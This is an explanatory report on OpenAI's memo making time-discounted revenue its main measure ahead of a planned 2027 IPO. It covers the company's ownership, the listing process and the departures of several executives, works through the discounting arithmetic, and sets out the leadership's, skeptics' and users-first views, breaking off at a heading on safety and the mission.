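# OpenAI's choice of revenue as its main measure before its planned IPO

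## OpenAI, its planned listing and the measures it has used

On December 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace metrics such as weekly users as the company's main measure. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, plans to list its shares on a stock exchange in 2027, and Brockman tied the change to the scrutiny that a listing brings.

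A north star metric is the single measure a company asks its staff to use when choosing and judging their work. Time-discounted revenue means expected future sales, with later sales counted for less. OpenAI has not published the memo. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported on it the next day. Other outlets retold Bloomberg's story; *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) quoted several of Brockman's sentences.

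### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and then added one source of revenue after another. Its finance chief described them at the start of the year in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Consumers can pay a regular subscription fee to get more than the free version offers. Companies buy workplace subscriptions for their teams, to which OpenAI has added charges that rise with use. Developers and large firms can also build OpenAI's models into their own software through an API, a connection by which one program sends requests to another, and OpenAI bills them by the amount of text the models process. The free version of ChatGPT brings in money from advertisers and merchants through its advertising and shopping features. Friar also expected new kinds of contract in fields such as drug discovery, where OpenAI might license its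 work or take a payment that depends on results.

Brockman said on November 4, 2026 that business customers now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026), a short Chinese news report. The report also says that OpenAI trailed its rival Anthropic in the business market in the first half of the year, and that its business sales passed consumer sales after a series of product launches in the third quarter.

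This mix matters to the choice of measure because users and revenue come from partly different places. In December OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story. On those numbers, roughly one user in twelve pays for a subscription. The other eleven use OpenAI's computing power each time they ask something, but bring in revenue only through advertising and shopping, or if they later subscribe. A bank that runs its customer service on OpenAI's models could pay a great deal through the API without adding anyone to ChatGPT's weekly count.

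### Who owns the company and who controls it

Brockman, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the present arrangement, which dates from October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. In the planned IPO, the public would buy shares in the Group.

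When the new structure took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace directors at any time, through special rights that no other shareholder has. At the outset, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the Group's board, and one more was to leave the Group's board within a year.

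The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the Group's success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* values the Foundation's shares at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at another $26.8 billion. Those rights include a warrant, a contract that gives the Foundation significant extra shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The Foundation, which exists to guard the mission, therefore grows richer as the company does, and OpenAI presents this as a way of keeping the mission and commercial success together.

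The percentages have changed since then because OpenAI has sold many new shares. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. The deal valued the existing business at $730 billion. The round had grown to $122 billion by the time it closed, bringing the total valuation to $852 billion. SoftBank paid its $30 billion in three equal instalments, the last on October 1. It has now invested $64.6 billion in total and owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a report on SoftBank's results.

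OpenAI has given no newer percentage for the Foundation. If the new investors received $122 billion of shares in a company worth $852 billion, they own about 14% of it. If the Foundation bought nothing in the round, it would keep about 86% of its former 26% share, or roughly 22% of the company. This estimate leaves out any shares OpenAI has since issued to staff or others, so the true figure could be lower. The Foundation's power to appoint the board comes from its special rights, so a smaller stake does not reduce it.

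A later figure for Microsoft's stake comes from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it must file as a listed company. According to a post on the aggregator bubbles.town, the filing gave the stake as approximately 27% for the quarter that ended on March 31. This figure is "as-converted", meaning that it counts any securities that can turn into ordinary shares as if they had already done so. SoftBank's instalments began the day after that quarter ended, so Microsoft's share has probably fallen too.

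Several of these shareholders also do business with OpenAI, so they stand to gain from more than the value of their shares. Amazon signed a strategic partnership along with its investment, and Nvidia agreed to provide computing capacity. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that the company earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of its revenue from customers.

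### What a listing involves

An IPO, or initial public offering, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. In the United States, a company planning an IPO must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The document contains audited accounts, a description of the business and its risks, management's explanation of the results, the pay of top executives, the holdings of large shareholders and the company's dealings with them. The SEC's staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether the shares are a good buy. They send questions and review amended versions until they have no more questions. Once its shares trade, the company must keep publishing accounts regularly and report important events promptly.

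Revenue stands out among these disclosures because accounting standards define it and outside auditors check it. No such standard defines a "weekly user". Many companies report user numbers, but each decides what counts as use, and the SEC mainly asks that it explain its method and any changes to it. Annualized revenue and time-discounted revenue are also a company's own calculations, despite their names.

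In a confidential filing, a company sends the SEC a draft of its registration statement without publishing it. The SEC staff ask questions and the company makes corrections in private, so rivals and investors do not see the accounts. The company can also delay or withdraw the filing without public embarrassment. It must publish the document at least fifteen days before its executives start meeting investors to promote the shares. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, so reporters have had to rely on leaks and the company's own announcements.

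In the same month, chief executive Altman reportedly told employees to expect a listing within the next year (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion (cited in Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026).

Friar was more definite at a staff meeting in August, saying that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) repeats a CNBC report of her remarks, which cited two people familiar with them. Friar called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and argued that OpenAI could choose when to list because it had already raised $122 billion. She also told staff not to worry if Anthropic, which had also filed confidentially, listed first.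 Brockman was a little more guarded on November 4. After what he called a tough first half of the year, he said only that OpenAI could be ready to list in 2027, 新浪网 reports. OpenAI had announced no date when he wrote to staff a month later.

### Why a memo from Brockman counts

Brockman is OpenAI's president and a co-founder (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). For most of the company's history, people knew him as an engineer. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Brockman resigned within hours in solidarity, and both soon returned. At the start of 2026, other executives ran the products and the sales force.

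Most of them left during the year. Parekh (2026) lists the exits in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Verge. The head of the video product Sora, the vice president for science and the technology chief for business applications left in April. Fidji Simo, who led the work of turning OpenAI's models into products, went on medical leave and formally stepped down in July. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August after eight months in the job. Brad Lightcap, who had been chief operating officer for years, announced his departure the same month.

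Their work passed to Brockman in stages. He took over product development, including work on a "super app", when Simo went on leave. A reorganization then gave him what OpenAI calls its "scaling" arm, which includes nearly all of the commercial operation. Brockman reports only to Altman, who remains chief executive. So when Brockman told employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, most of them worked for him, and he could promote, fund or stop their proposals.

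Observers disagree about what the departures mean. The experts The Verge consulted treated turnover on this scale as a warning sign. Parekh saw it as a deliberate change from a research laboratory with several prominent executives to an operating company run by one person, "pointed at revenue". The memo fits his August description well, but it does not show that anyone planned the departures for that purpose, and two of them began as medical leaves.

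### The measures before December 2026

Weekly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a week. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe on Sunday counts the same as a programmer who works with it all day from Monday to Friday. The measure shows how widely people have adopted a product, but little about how much they use it or what they pay.

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Suppose a company sells $1 million of software in January and its monthly sales rise evenly to $5 million in December. Its annualized revenue in December is twelve times $5 million, or $60 million, although it sold only $36 million over the year. The figure is a projection that is accurate only if sales stay at the latest level. The gap between annualized revenue and actual sales can be wide in a fast-growing company. For 2025, Friar put OpenAI's annualized revenue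 at more than $20 billion, while its sales for the year were $13 billion, according to figures Stan cites.

Gross and net revenue differ when a company sells through a partner, as AI developers often do through the big cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model, and the provider keeps $20 and passes on $80, the developer's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80. The developer receives the same cash under either method. Two companies with identical businesses can therefore report different sales, so comparing them means little without knowing which method each used.

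OpenAI often cited user numbers, usually among the first points in its case for itself. Friar wrote in January that weekly and daily active users both "continue to produce all-time highs". In its February announcement of the $110 billion investment, OpenAI used user numbers as its evidence of scale, saying that weekly users of Codex, its programming tool, had more than tripled since the start of the year to 1.6 million and that more than 9 million business users were paying for ChatGPT. Ten months later, the company was still announcing its weekly user total.

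The number of users was never OpenAI's only measure. In the same January post, Friar gave three years of figures for annualized revenue ($2 billion, $6 billion and then more than $20 billion) and for computing capacity, which had grown at almost the same pace, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. She argued that the two move together, and she described revenue as the measure of OpenAI's ability to serve customers. In her account, more computing power makes better models possible, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue buys more computing power. She did not say that any one of these measures should take priority over the others.

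OpenAI also had internal revenue targets well before the memo. It had aimed for $10 billion in 2025, Stan reports, and it had set another target for the last quarter of 2026, which it was missing by nearly 20% at the end of November. According to 凤凰网's Chinese paraphrase of Bloomberg's report, Brockman told staff that user numbers would no longer be the most important core metric, which implies that the company had treated them as such internally. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still plans to increase its number of weekly users.

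## What the memo says and how the new measure works

CNBC also reviewed the memo and reported on it on December 4, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Tells Employees to Embrace Wall Street Pressure Ahead of 2027 IPO* (2026), which credits Bloomberg with the first report. Other accounts of the memo rely on these two outlets.

At least one passage, in which Brockman told staff which pressures to accept and which to resist, appears in the same words in reports citing CNBC and Bloomberg. International Business Times takes it from CNBC, and *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) credits it to Bloomberg. The other quotations come mostly from retellings of Bloomberg's story. The Chinese versions agree closely with the English ones, which makes a copying error unlikely, but they all go back to the same report and do not confirm it independently.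 An OpenAI spokesperson's statement about growth in business sales, advertising and cybersecurity, as quoted by 凤凰网, does not dispute anything in the memo.

### What Brockman told staff

Brockman's main instruction was for all employees to consider a project's effect on revenue more directly before pursuing it. Faisal puts this more strongly, writing that staff must now weigh every project by its direct effect on revenue. A team that only has to consider revenue can still choose a project for another reason, which a strict ranking by revenue would not allow. None of these accounts mentions a minimum score, a form or a committee that checks the estimates.

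He then explained why weekly users should no longer guide the work. He called them a "proxy metric", meaning a measure people follow because they expect it to lead to what they really want. He wrote that such metrics "require a second step to turn into revenue". For ChatGPT, that step is a free user subscribing or an advertiser paying to reach that user. A team can count millions of new users as a success even if the second step never happens.

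Brockman also wanted faster results. "Two years is an eternity in AI," he wrote, and he thought this was especially true of the next two. He therefore wanted most projects to have a shorter horizon, "like six months". In the sentences quoted, he gave the speed of AI development as his reason and did not cite the quarterly calendar of a listed company.

The memo tied revenue to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Brockman wrote that "top-line revenue", or total sales before costs, would be OpenAI's most important business metric, and that efficiency helps increase it. If OpenAI needs less compute for each task, it can use more for work that brings in money.

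OpenAI will still make long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs. It will also keep its general reasoning models, which work through problems in steps before answering, at the frontier. Brockman called this the company's most consistent investment. According to International Business Times, the memo also reaffirmed access to free and low-cost ChatGPT plans, though the retellings of Bloomberg's story don't mention this.

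Brockman wrote that staff should welcome the pressures that go along with good business discipline but "resist those which get in the way of the mission". The International Business Times headline includes only the first instruction. The second limits the pursuit of revenue, but in the quoted text Brockman does not say how to recognize a pressure that gets in the way of the mission or who would decide.

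The accounts also don't say whether anyone's pay, promotion or budget depends on the new measure. If bonuses or computing power go to the teams with the highest scores, staff have a strong reason to follow the measure, but also to inflate their forecasts. If nothing depends on it, the memo may change little beyond how people argue for their projects.

### The formula

Brockman took the idea of discounting from finance. Both 凤凰网 and China News Service's *OpenAI冲刺IPO前紧急变阵* (2026), another Chinese account of the Bloomberg story, equate the new measure with the present value of future revenue, though neither attributes a definition to Brockman. The standard formula is:

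**Time-discounted revenue = the sum, over all future periods t, of (expected revenue in period t) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Here t is the time from now in years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage used to convert future dollars to their value today. At a rate of 10%, $1.10 of sales in one year counts as $1.00 today, and so does $1.21 in two years. "Expected" means weighted by probability. A project with an even chance of bringing in $200 million or nothing has an expected revenue of $100 million.

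To use the formula for a project, staff would have to estimate how much more OpenAI would sell with the project than without it. For example, if a cheaper subscription plan brought in $300 million of sales, but $200 million of that came from customers who would otherwise have spent the same total on a more expensive plan, the cheaper plan would add only $100 million. Staff would then need a date for each sum and a discount rate. The accounts of the memo do not specify the rate, how many years of sales to count, or whether sales through a cloud provider include the provider's share.

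The rate can decide which project ranks higher. Suppose project A would bring in $1.0 billion in six months, and project B $1.5 billion in two years. The exponent is 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

| Discount rate | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 billion | $1.50 billion | B |
| 10% | $0.95 billion | $1.24 billion | B |
| 20% | $0.91 billion | $1.04 billion | B |
| 31% | $0.87 billion | $0.87 billion | about equal |
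| 50% | $0.82 billion | $0.67 billion | A |

The two scores are equal at a discount rate of about 31%, where (1 + r)^1.5 = 1.5. Large, established companies commonly use rates near 10%, and at that rate B scores clearly higher. Discounting alone therefore does not lead to a six-month horizon, and someone who wants staff to choose A needs another reason.

One possible reason is that later sales are very uncertain. Suppose that each year there is a 16% chance that a rival's product wipes out all further sales from the project. This affects B much more than A, because B has to survive for two years. With this risk included, the two projects score about the same even at a discount rate of 10%, and A scores higher if the risk is any greater. Brockman's remark that two years is an eternity in AI fits this reasoning, because a forecast of sales two years away deserves little confidence if models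 go out of date quickly. The estimator has to count the risk only once, either in the expected revenue or in the discount rate.

Another reason to prefer short projects is that they free their teams sooner. If A takes six months and B takes two years, A's team has eighteen months left for other work. At a discount rate of 10%, B is worth $0.29 billion more than A in today's money. A's team would create more value than B's if its later work added more than that, also in today's money. B should therefore be compared with everything the same people could do in two years, so a preference for short projects may make sense even if investors are patient.

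#### How it would treat users, drugs and new models

User growth still counts in the formula, but only to the extent that somebody expects it to produce sales. For example, a feature might add 10 million free users, 5% of whom will subscribe and pay $200 at the end of each of the first two years. That comes to $100 million a year, which scores about $174 million at a discount rate of 10% and $111 million at 50%. If only 2% subscribe, the score at 10% falls to $69 million. Brockman's "second step" is still there, but the team now has to estimate it before starting work. The score depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and remains an estimate itself until the users pay.

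Drug development shows why a company might want exceptions. If a drug brings in $1 billion ten years from now, that revenue counts as $386 million today at a rate of 10%, about $67 million at 31% and only $17 million at 50%. A rate high enough to make A beat B would therefore rule out most drug research, unless the eventual sales were enormous or partners paid OpenAI along the way. At a low rate, drug projects might do well without special treatment. Brockman singled them out, which suggests he expected the new rule to count against them, though he may just have wanted to reassure the staff who work on them.

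Brockman's case for reasoning models is different because it rests on revenue. He expected them to be "the most important foundation of two-year revenue". But it is hard to divide the credit for revenue between a model and the products that use it. Suppose a programming tool earns $4 billion with the present model and $10 billion with a better one, and that the model earns nothing without a tool to sell it through. The model team can claim $6 billion, since sales would be that much lower without its work. The tool's team can claim all $10 billion, since there would be no sales without the tool. Together they claim $16 billion from a business that earns $10 billion. Each figure is right for deciding whether to cancel that team's project alone, but OpenAI could not add them up to plan its sales or use them to share out bonuses. Brockman avoided this problem for the models by committing to them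 in advance.

### Revenue without costs

Costs do not appear anywhere in the formula. Finance textbooks recommend net present value for choosing projects, and it differs in just this respect:

**Net present value = the sum, over all periods t, of (expected cash received − expected cash spent in period t) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Suppose A costs $0.5 billion and B costs $1.6 billion, paid at the start. B loses $100 million even before discounting, because it takes in only $1.5 billion. At a 10% discount rate, B's net present value is $1.24 billion minus $1.6 billion, a loss of about $360 million. A's net present value is $0.95 billion minus $0.5 billion, a gain of about $450 million. B still has the higher time-discounted revenue, so a team that used only this score would choose B.

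A higher discount rate would switch the choice to A, but only because A's sales come sooner. If A were the costly project and B the cheap one, the higher rate would lead to the wrong choice, because discounting adjusts for when a sale happens but not for whether it covers its costs.

The omission matters more for an AI company than for a traditional software company, which can often serve one more customer for almost nothing. OpenAI needs computing power for every answer. If a customer pays $200 a month and uses $250 worth of computing power, each such customer adds $200 to monthly revenue and $50 to monthly losses. A team could raise its score by cutting prices to attract many more heavy users, as long as total sales rose.

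In the quoted sentences, Brockman mentions revenue, efficiency and discipline. The word "profitability" comes from International Business Times' description of the new direction, and a revenue target does not guarantee profit. Brockman comes closest to addressing costs in his remark about efficiency.

### How far compute efficiency helps

The remark is sound if computing power is scarce. Suppose computing power is the only cost of A and B, at $10 million per block of capacity. A needs 50 blocks and B needs 160. OpenAI has 160 blocks, which it has already agreed to pay for, and cannot get more for now. Choosing B would use all of them, while choosing A would leave 110 for something else.

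B's score of $1.24 billion should therefore be compared with A's $0.95 billion plus whatever the remaining blocks can earn. A is the better choice if those blocks earn more than $0.29 billion. Managers who want the most revenue from a fixed supply of computing power would look at revenue per block, which is about $19 million for A and $8 million for B. They would reject wasteful projects because those take capacity from better ones, even though the measure doesn't subtract costs.

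The revenue target then leads to the same choice as a profit target. OpenAI pays $1.6 billion for its 160 blocks whichever projects it picks, so the plan with the highest sales also leaves the most money. This holds even if the 110 blocks have no other use. OpenAI should then choose B, because B recovers more of the money spent on the blocks.

The argument depends on a fixed supply of capacity. Once OpenAI can rent or build more, it has to decide how much to buy, and the two targets can lead to different decisions again. Suppose another project, C, would bring in $0.3 billion in today's money and need 50 new blocks costing $0.5 billion. A manager with a profit target would reject it because it loses $0.2 billion, but one with a revenue target would approve it because it raises revenue.

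OpenAI's capacity is close to fixed over a few months, because data centers take longer than that to build. Over several years, the company can choose how much capacity to add, as the roughly tenfold growth in Friar's figures shows. Brockman's point therefore applies best to the six-month projects he wanted most staff to pursue. It does much less to prevent overspending on new data centers, which cost far more and involve commitments that last for years.

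It also assumes that customers are waiting for the capacity that a more efficient model frees. If OpenAI halves the computing power behind each answer and can sell the freed capacity, its revenue rises. If it has too few buyers, the improvement cuts costs but does not raise revenue. Weak demand is a real possibility, since Faisal reports that a lukewarm reception for the GPT-6.2 model was blamed for the sales shortfall reported on the day of the memo. The argument does not apply to salaries, marketing and sales commissions, because saving computing power does not reduce them.

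Scarce computing power also creates a conflict over research, because a chip can't train next year's model and serve paying customers at the same time. With a high discount rate, selling the chip's time today will often score better than using it for training, because the returns from training come later. Greater efficiency gives the company more computing power to divide between the two, but doesn't remove the conflict. The promise to stay at the frontier of reasoning models reserves some of that power for research, but nobody has reported how much.

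### Time-discounted, top-line or near-term

Brockman said that OpenAI's north star would be time-discounted revenue and that its most important business metric would be top-line revenue. Constantin and Faisal both write that "near-term" revenue now comes first, and 凤凰网 reports that the company is urging staff to put work that raises revenue in the short term ahead of expanding the user base. Prioritizing time-discounted, top-line or near-term revenue can lead to different choices of projects.

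Companies normally report top-line revenue for a period that has ended. Accountants can check it, but managers can't use it to rank projects that have not begun. Time-discounted revenue makes that ranking possible because it is a forecast, which also means no auditor can confirm it when the decision is made. If A and B both started at the beginning of 2027, A would add $1.0 billion to that year's top line and B would add nothing, but B would have the higher time-discounted revenue at a discount rate of 10%. A manager who followed the formula would therefore choose B, even though choosing A would produce better accounts for 2027, the year of the planned listing.

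The two phrases are compatible if they serve different purposes. Staff would use the discounted forecast to pick projects, and the company would use actual sales to judge the results and report them to investors. This is a natural reading of the memo, but it is an inference. Even under this reading, staff could still be tempted to favor projects that will bring in revenue in time for the next set of accounts.

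The new measure discounts later sales, giving them gradually less weight but never zero. "Near-term revenue" is therefore too narrow a definition, because a target for near-term sales would ignore everything after a cutoff date. The phrase is a fair summary of the memo's instruction that most projects plan for about six months. But Brockman justified the company's most consistent investment by its "two-year revenue", which also counts against a six-month cutoff. 凤凰网 takes this to mean revenue over the next two years, although the English could also mean revenue two years from now. On either reading, he was looking up to two years ahead.

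## Four views of making revenue the main measure

Brockman wrote about the new measure directly. Most others whose arguments are relevant wrote before December 2026 or about companies in general, so their reasons may apply to the memo, but they have not judged the memo itself.

### The leadership's case

Brockman gave his reasons briefly in the memo. Friar's January essay contains fuller versions of some of them, as does an interview Brockman gave in September to Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. Put together, they support this argument:

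1. People pay for a product only if they expect it to be worth at least its price, so revenue is evidence that OpenAI's work is useful.
2. OpenAI has too little computing power to pursue every good idea, and expected revenue gives it a common scale for choosing.
3. The mission needs much more computing power, and revenue pays for it.
4. Staff should therefore consider first how much revenue a project will bring.

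On the first premise, Friar wrote that OpenAI's business model should grow with the value its models deliver. She argued that developers and companies that build on the API spend "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". She also set a condition for any new way of charging: "If it does not add value, it does not belong." The reasoning is familiar from economics. A weekly user count treats someone who opens ChatGPT out of curiosity the same as someone who renews a subscription, although the first gives up a few seconds and the second gives up whatever else the money would have bought. Renewals are especially good evidence of value because the customer has already tried the product and could leave.

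The second premise is that OpenAI needs discipline. Brockman told Thompson that the field was moving so fast, and OpenAI was so short of computing power, that "you've got to focus". His example was Sora, the video product. He called the technology amazing, but OpenAI canceled the product because it could not give entertainment priority over other work. He also described long internal debates about whether the huge consumer business had made OpenAI late to serve companies. He said people could argue the question from almost any angle and "they all have a point". A common scale can settle such debates. User numbers cannot provide one because a video app and a bank's customer service system add such different numbers of users, but both can bring in revenue. Brockman did not tell Thompson that revenue had decided Sora's fate. The memo proposed revenue as the test three months later.

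The third premise connects sales to the mission. Brockman said OpenAI's underlying aim was to have more AI capability in the world and more people benefiting from it. Friar called compute the scarcest resource in AI and said that with more of it OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster. In her account, revenue also helps the company judge how much compute to order. OpenAI has to commit years ahead, and she wrote that it commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". Paying customers indicate demand more clearly than free users, who might leave if they had to pay. Their money also matters more when investors hesitate, and Constantin reports that OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round when the memo went out.

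Brockman can hold this view and still value free users. In September he called ChatGPT's billion users "an investment" that would pay off as models improved. He admitted that people who use the chatbot only as a search engine may not notice a more intelligent model. OpenAI's task was to lead them toward agents, AI systems that do things such as book tickets. Any sales that followed would count toward the new measure.

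Reporters have suggested less idealistic motives. Faisal thinks OpenAI wants to give investors a simpler story, based on revenue it can already count instead of users it hopes to convert. His explanation fits top-line revenue better than the time-discounted forecast. 凤凰网 presents the change as a sign of growing pressure from Anthropic and other rivals. The argument for using revenue could still be sound, though either motive may be real.

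### The financial skeptics' case

Financial skeptics object to revenue as the main measure because it leaves out costs, so a team can raise its score with sales that lose money.

Their first premise is that OpenAI loses a great deal of money. Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company had enormous operating losses the whole time its sales were growing. Landymore, who writes for the technology site Futurism, added that OpenAI has used annualized revenue to justify its spending, while investors want a clearer picture. The article came out the day after the memo but does not discuss it or propose another measure.

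A second premise is that some AI sales may not reflect outside demand. In a skeptical reply to Friar's January essay, Tom's Hardware described AI as a circular economy in which one company's investment becomes the next company's revenue and comparatively little money enters from outside. Suppose an AI developer invests $100 million in a startup, and the startup spends $60 million of it on the developer's models. The developer's revenue rises by $60 million from its own money, while its cash falls by $40 million before counting the cost of running the models.

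The skeptics' view implies, by ordinary financial reasoning, that a company in this position should guide its decisions by gross margin and cash burn, though neither Landymore nor Tom's Hardware draws this conclusion about the memo. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, and cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in.

Skeptics can also cite the economist William Baumol, who argued in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that managers of large firms often try to maximize sales instead of profit. Such a firm sets lower prices than a profit-seeking one would, because it accepts extra sales even when they add more to costs than to revenue. Suppose that 100 million people would use an AI assistant if it were free, and that each $1 added to the monthly price drives away 1 million of them. The table shows what happens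 if each subscriber costs the company $40 or $60 a month in computing power.

| Monthly price | Subscribers | Monthly revenue | Profit if each costs $40 | Profit if each costs $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 million | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| $70 | 30 million | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $80 | 20 million | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |

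A manager who wants the most revenue charges $50 whether a subscriber costs $40 or $60. One who wants the most profit charges $70 at the lower cost and $80 at the higher one. When the cost is $60, the $50 price loses $500 million a month, so a revenue target can reward managers for selling at a loss.

The managers Baumol described pursued sales only as long as profits stayed high enough to satisfy shareholders. Accounts of Brockman's memo include no minimum profit, although OpenAI's budgets may contain one.

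Skeptics have a good reply to the usual claim that growth will cure a young company's losses. Growth cures losses that come from fixed costs, which stay the same however many customers there are. A company that spends $50 million to build an app and earns $5 on each customer breaks even at 10 million customers. If it loses $5 on each customer instead, it has lost $100 million by then, and further growth increases the loss. Sales could be identical in both cases, but margins would differ from the first customer. To make this argument against OpenAI, a skeptic has to show which kind of loss the company is making.

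The journalist Will Lockett, whom Semafor quoted in April 2026, had a different doubt, which was whether enough people would ever pay. He thought OpenAI's business model depended on AI agents that could replace human labor, and that such agents did not work and probably never would. OpenAI's annualized revenue has roughly doubled since then, which makes his doubt much less plausible. The growth does not affect the argument about margins, which is about whether customers pay enough rather than whether they are willing to pay.

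### The case for users first

Some leading advocates of the north star metric, an idea from management advice, tell companies not to use revenue as theirs. Amplitude's *What Makes a Good vs Bad North Star Metric* (2024) credits the term to Sean Ellis and the "growth-hacking" community, marketers who use rapid experiments to find ways to grow startups. Ellis defined it in GrowthHackers' *Growth Needs a North Star Metric* as the single metric that best captures the core value a product delivers to its customers.

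Ellis wanted companies to stop chasing brief bursts of growth and build a lasting customer base. He advised them to find out what their most loyal customers get from the product, express it as one number, and list what affects that number, such as new sign-ups and the share of users who return. Airbnb's number was nights booked, because each booked night benefits a guest and a host. A shared number also helps departments work together. The marketing team can bring people in, but the product and support teams largely determine whether those people benefit from the product.

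Ellis does not discuss revenue in that article. Amplitude explicitly says not to make revenue the north star, but to choose a measure that predicts it. It calls revenue a lagging indicator, meaning that it shows what has already happened. Amplitude's *Every Product Needs a North Star Metric* advises subscription businesses to look for behavior that predicts renewal. If customers who often run a certain report tend to renew, the measure might be based on use of that report. A business with free trials might count the trial accounts in which more than three people were active in the first week.

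Brian Balfour's *Don't Let Your North Star Metric Deceive You* similarly warns against software companies watching only monthly subscription revenue. Balfour argues that revenue is an output and can hide trouble with customers until the damage is done. Suppose 100 firms sign one-year contracts in January and 40 of them stop using the software in February. Monthly revenue stays the same until December, then drops by 40% if those firms do not renew. A measure of use would have revealed the problem ten months earlier, when the company still had time to fix it.

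Ward van Gasteren, a growth coach quoted by the marketing blog CXL, distinguishes revenue, which is the price a customer pays, from the north star metric, which is the value the customer gets in return. Free users pay nothing but may get a lot of value. Brockman told Thompson that about 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every week. If they subscribe at the same rate as other users, about 275 million of them pay nothing. A revenue forecast includes what they gain only if it leads to sales. OpenAI has an obvious reason to count that gain anyway, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity.

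OpenAI's own account of its growth lends support to putting users first. "Adoption drives revenue," Friar wrote in January. She added that people use AI more deeply and steadily as it becomes a habit, which makes income more predictable and helps OpenAI invest for the long term. An advocate of putting users first can argue that if adoption causes revenue, staff should work on adoption, which they can affect sooner. Friar did not draw that conclusion, and she might reject it, because she describes a cycle in which each part feeds the next.

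The journalist Reed Albergotti applied the argument to OpenAI itself in April, eight months before the memo. He wrote in Semafor that bringing in users was more important for the company than anything else, including sales. Consumer AI was so new, in his view, that current revenue showed very little about its prospects. Early investors in Google and Amazon could not have forecast income from businesses that did not yet exist, such as cloud computing. If ChatGPT became a kind of operating system connecting people's digital lives, OpenAI could compete with Apple and Google. Albergotti did not think a listing had to change this priority, because stock market investors had learned to judge new kinds of growth before and were used to taking big leaps of faith.

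#### What the doctrine implies about weekly users

The same writers give OpenAI's old measure little support. Amplitude lists daily active users as a bad north star, along with annual recurring revenue, page views and downloads, because a count of active people does not show what they got from the product. Amplitude is not entirely consistent, since it also uses active users as an example of Meta's north star. Ellis, too, accepted daily active users for Facebook, because a larger membership lets Facebook improve everyone's feed. That reason is weaker for ChatGPT, because the answer a person gets does not depend on whether their friends have joined.

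Amplitude once chose a stricter measure for its own software, the number of weekly users who got at least one question answered. A similar measure for ChatGPT might be the number of people each week who finish what they came to do. Amplitude and Brockman agree that a plain user count is a poor guide, but Amplitude would use a measure closer to what customers get from the product, while Brockman chose revenue.

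Brockman can partly answer the objection, because time-discounted revenue is a forecast and does not lag as last month's sales do. But the forecast requires present evidence, such as how often people return and how many renew. Someone who favors putting users first would ask why staff should not follow that evidence directly, without also having to guess about prices and dates.

Amplitude also advises against choosing a number that any one team can change on its own. John Cutler, who worked there and helped write its handbook, said the north star should be "one level out of reach". Each team instead works on one of three to five inputs. For a grocery delivery service whose north star is items delivered on time, the inputs might include the number of orders and items per order. OpenAI could do the same with revenue, giving one team the renewal rate and another the cost per answer. The memo,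 as reported, instead asks staff to think about revenue directly.

Amplitude sells software for tracking how people use products, so it gains when companies measure behavior. Others doubt that any single number is enough. Smart Bear's *Selecting the right product metrics (KPIs)* points out that executives want financial results, managers want accountability, and operations staff want to know that systems are stable and secure. Its author once believed in "one true metric" supported by a few operational figures, but no longer does.

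### The case from safety and the mission

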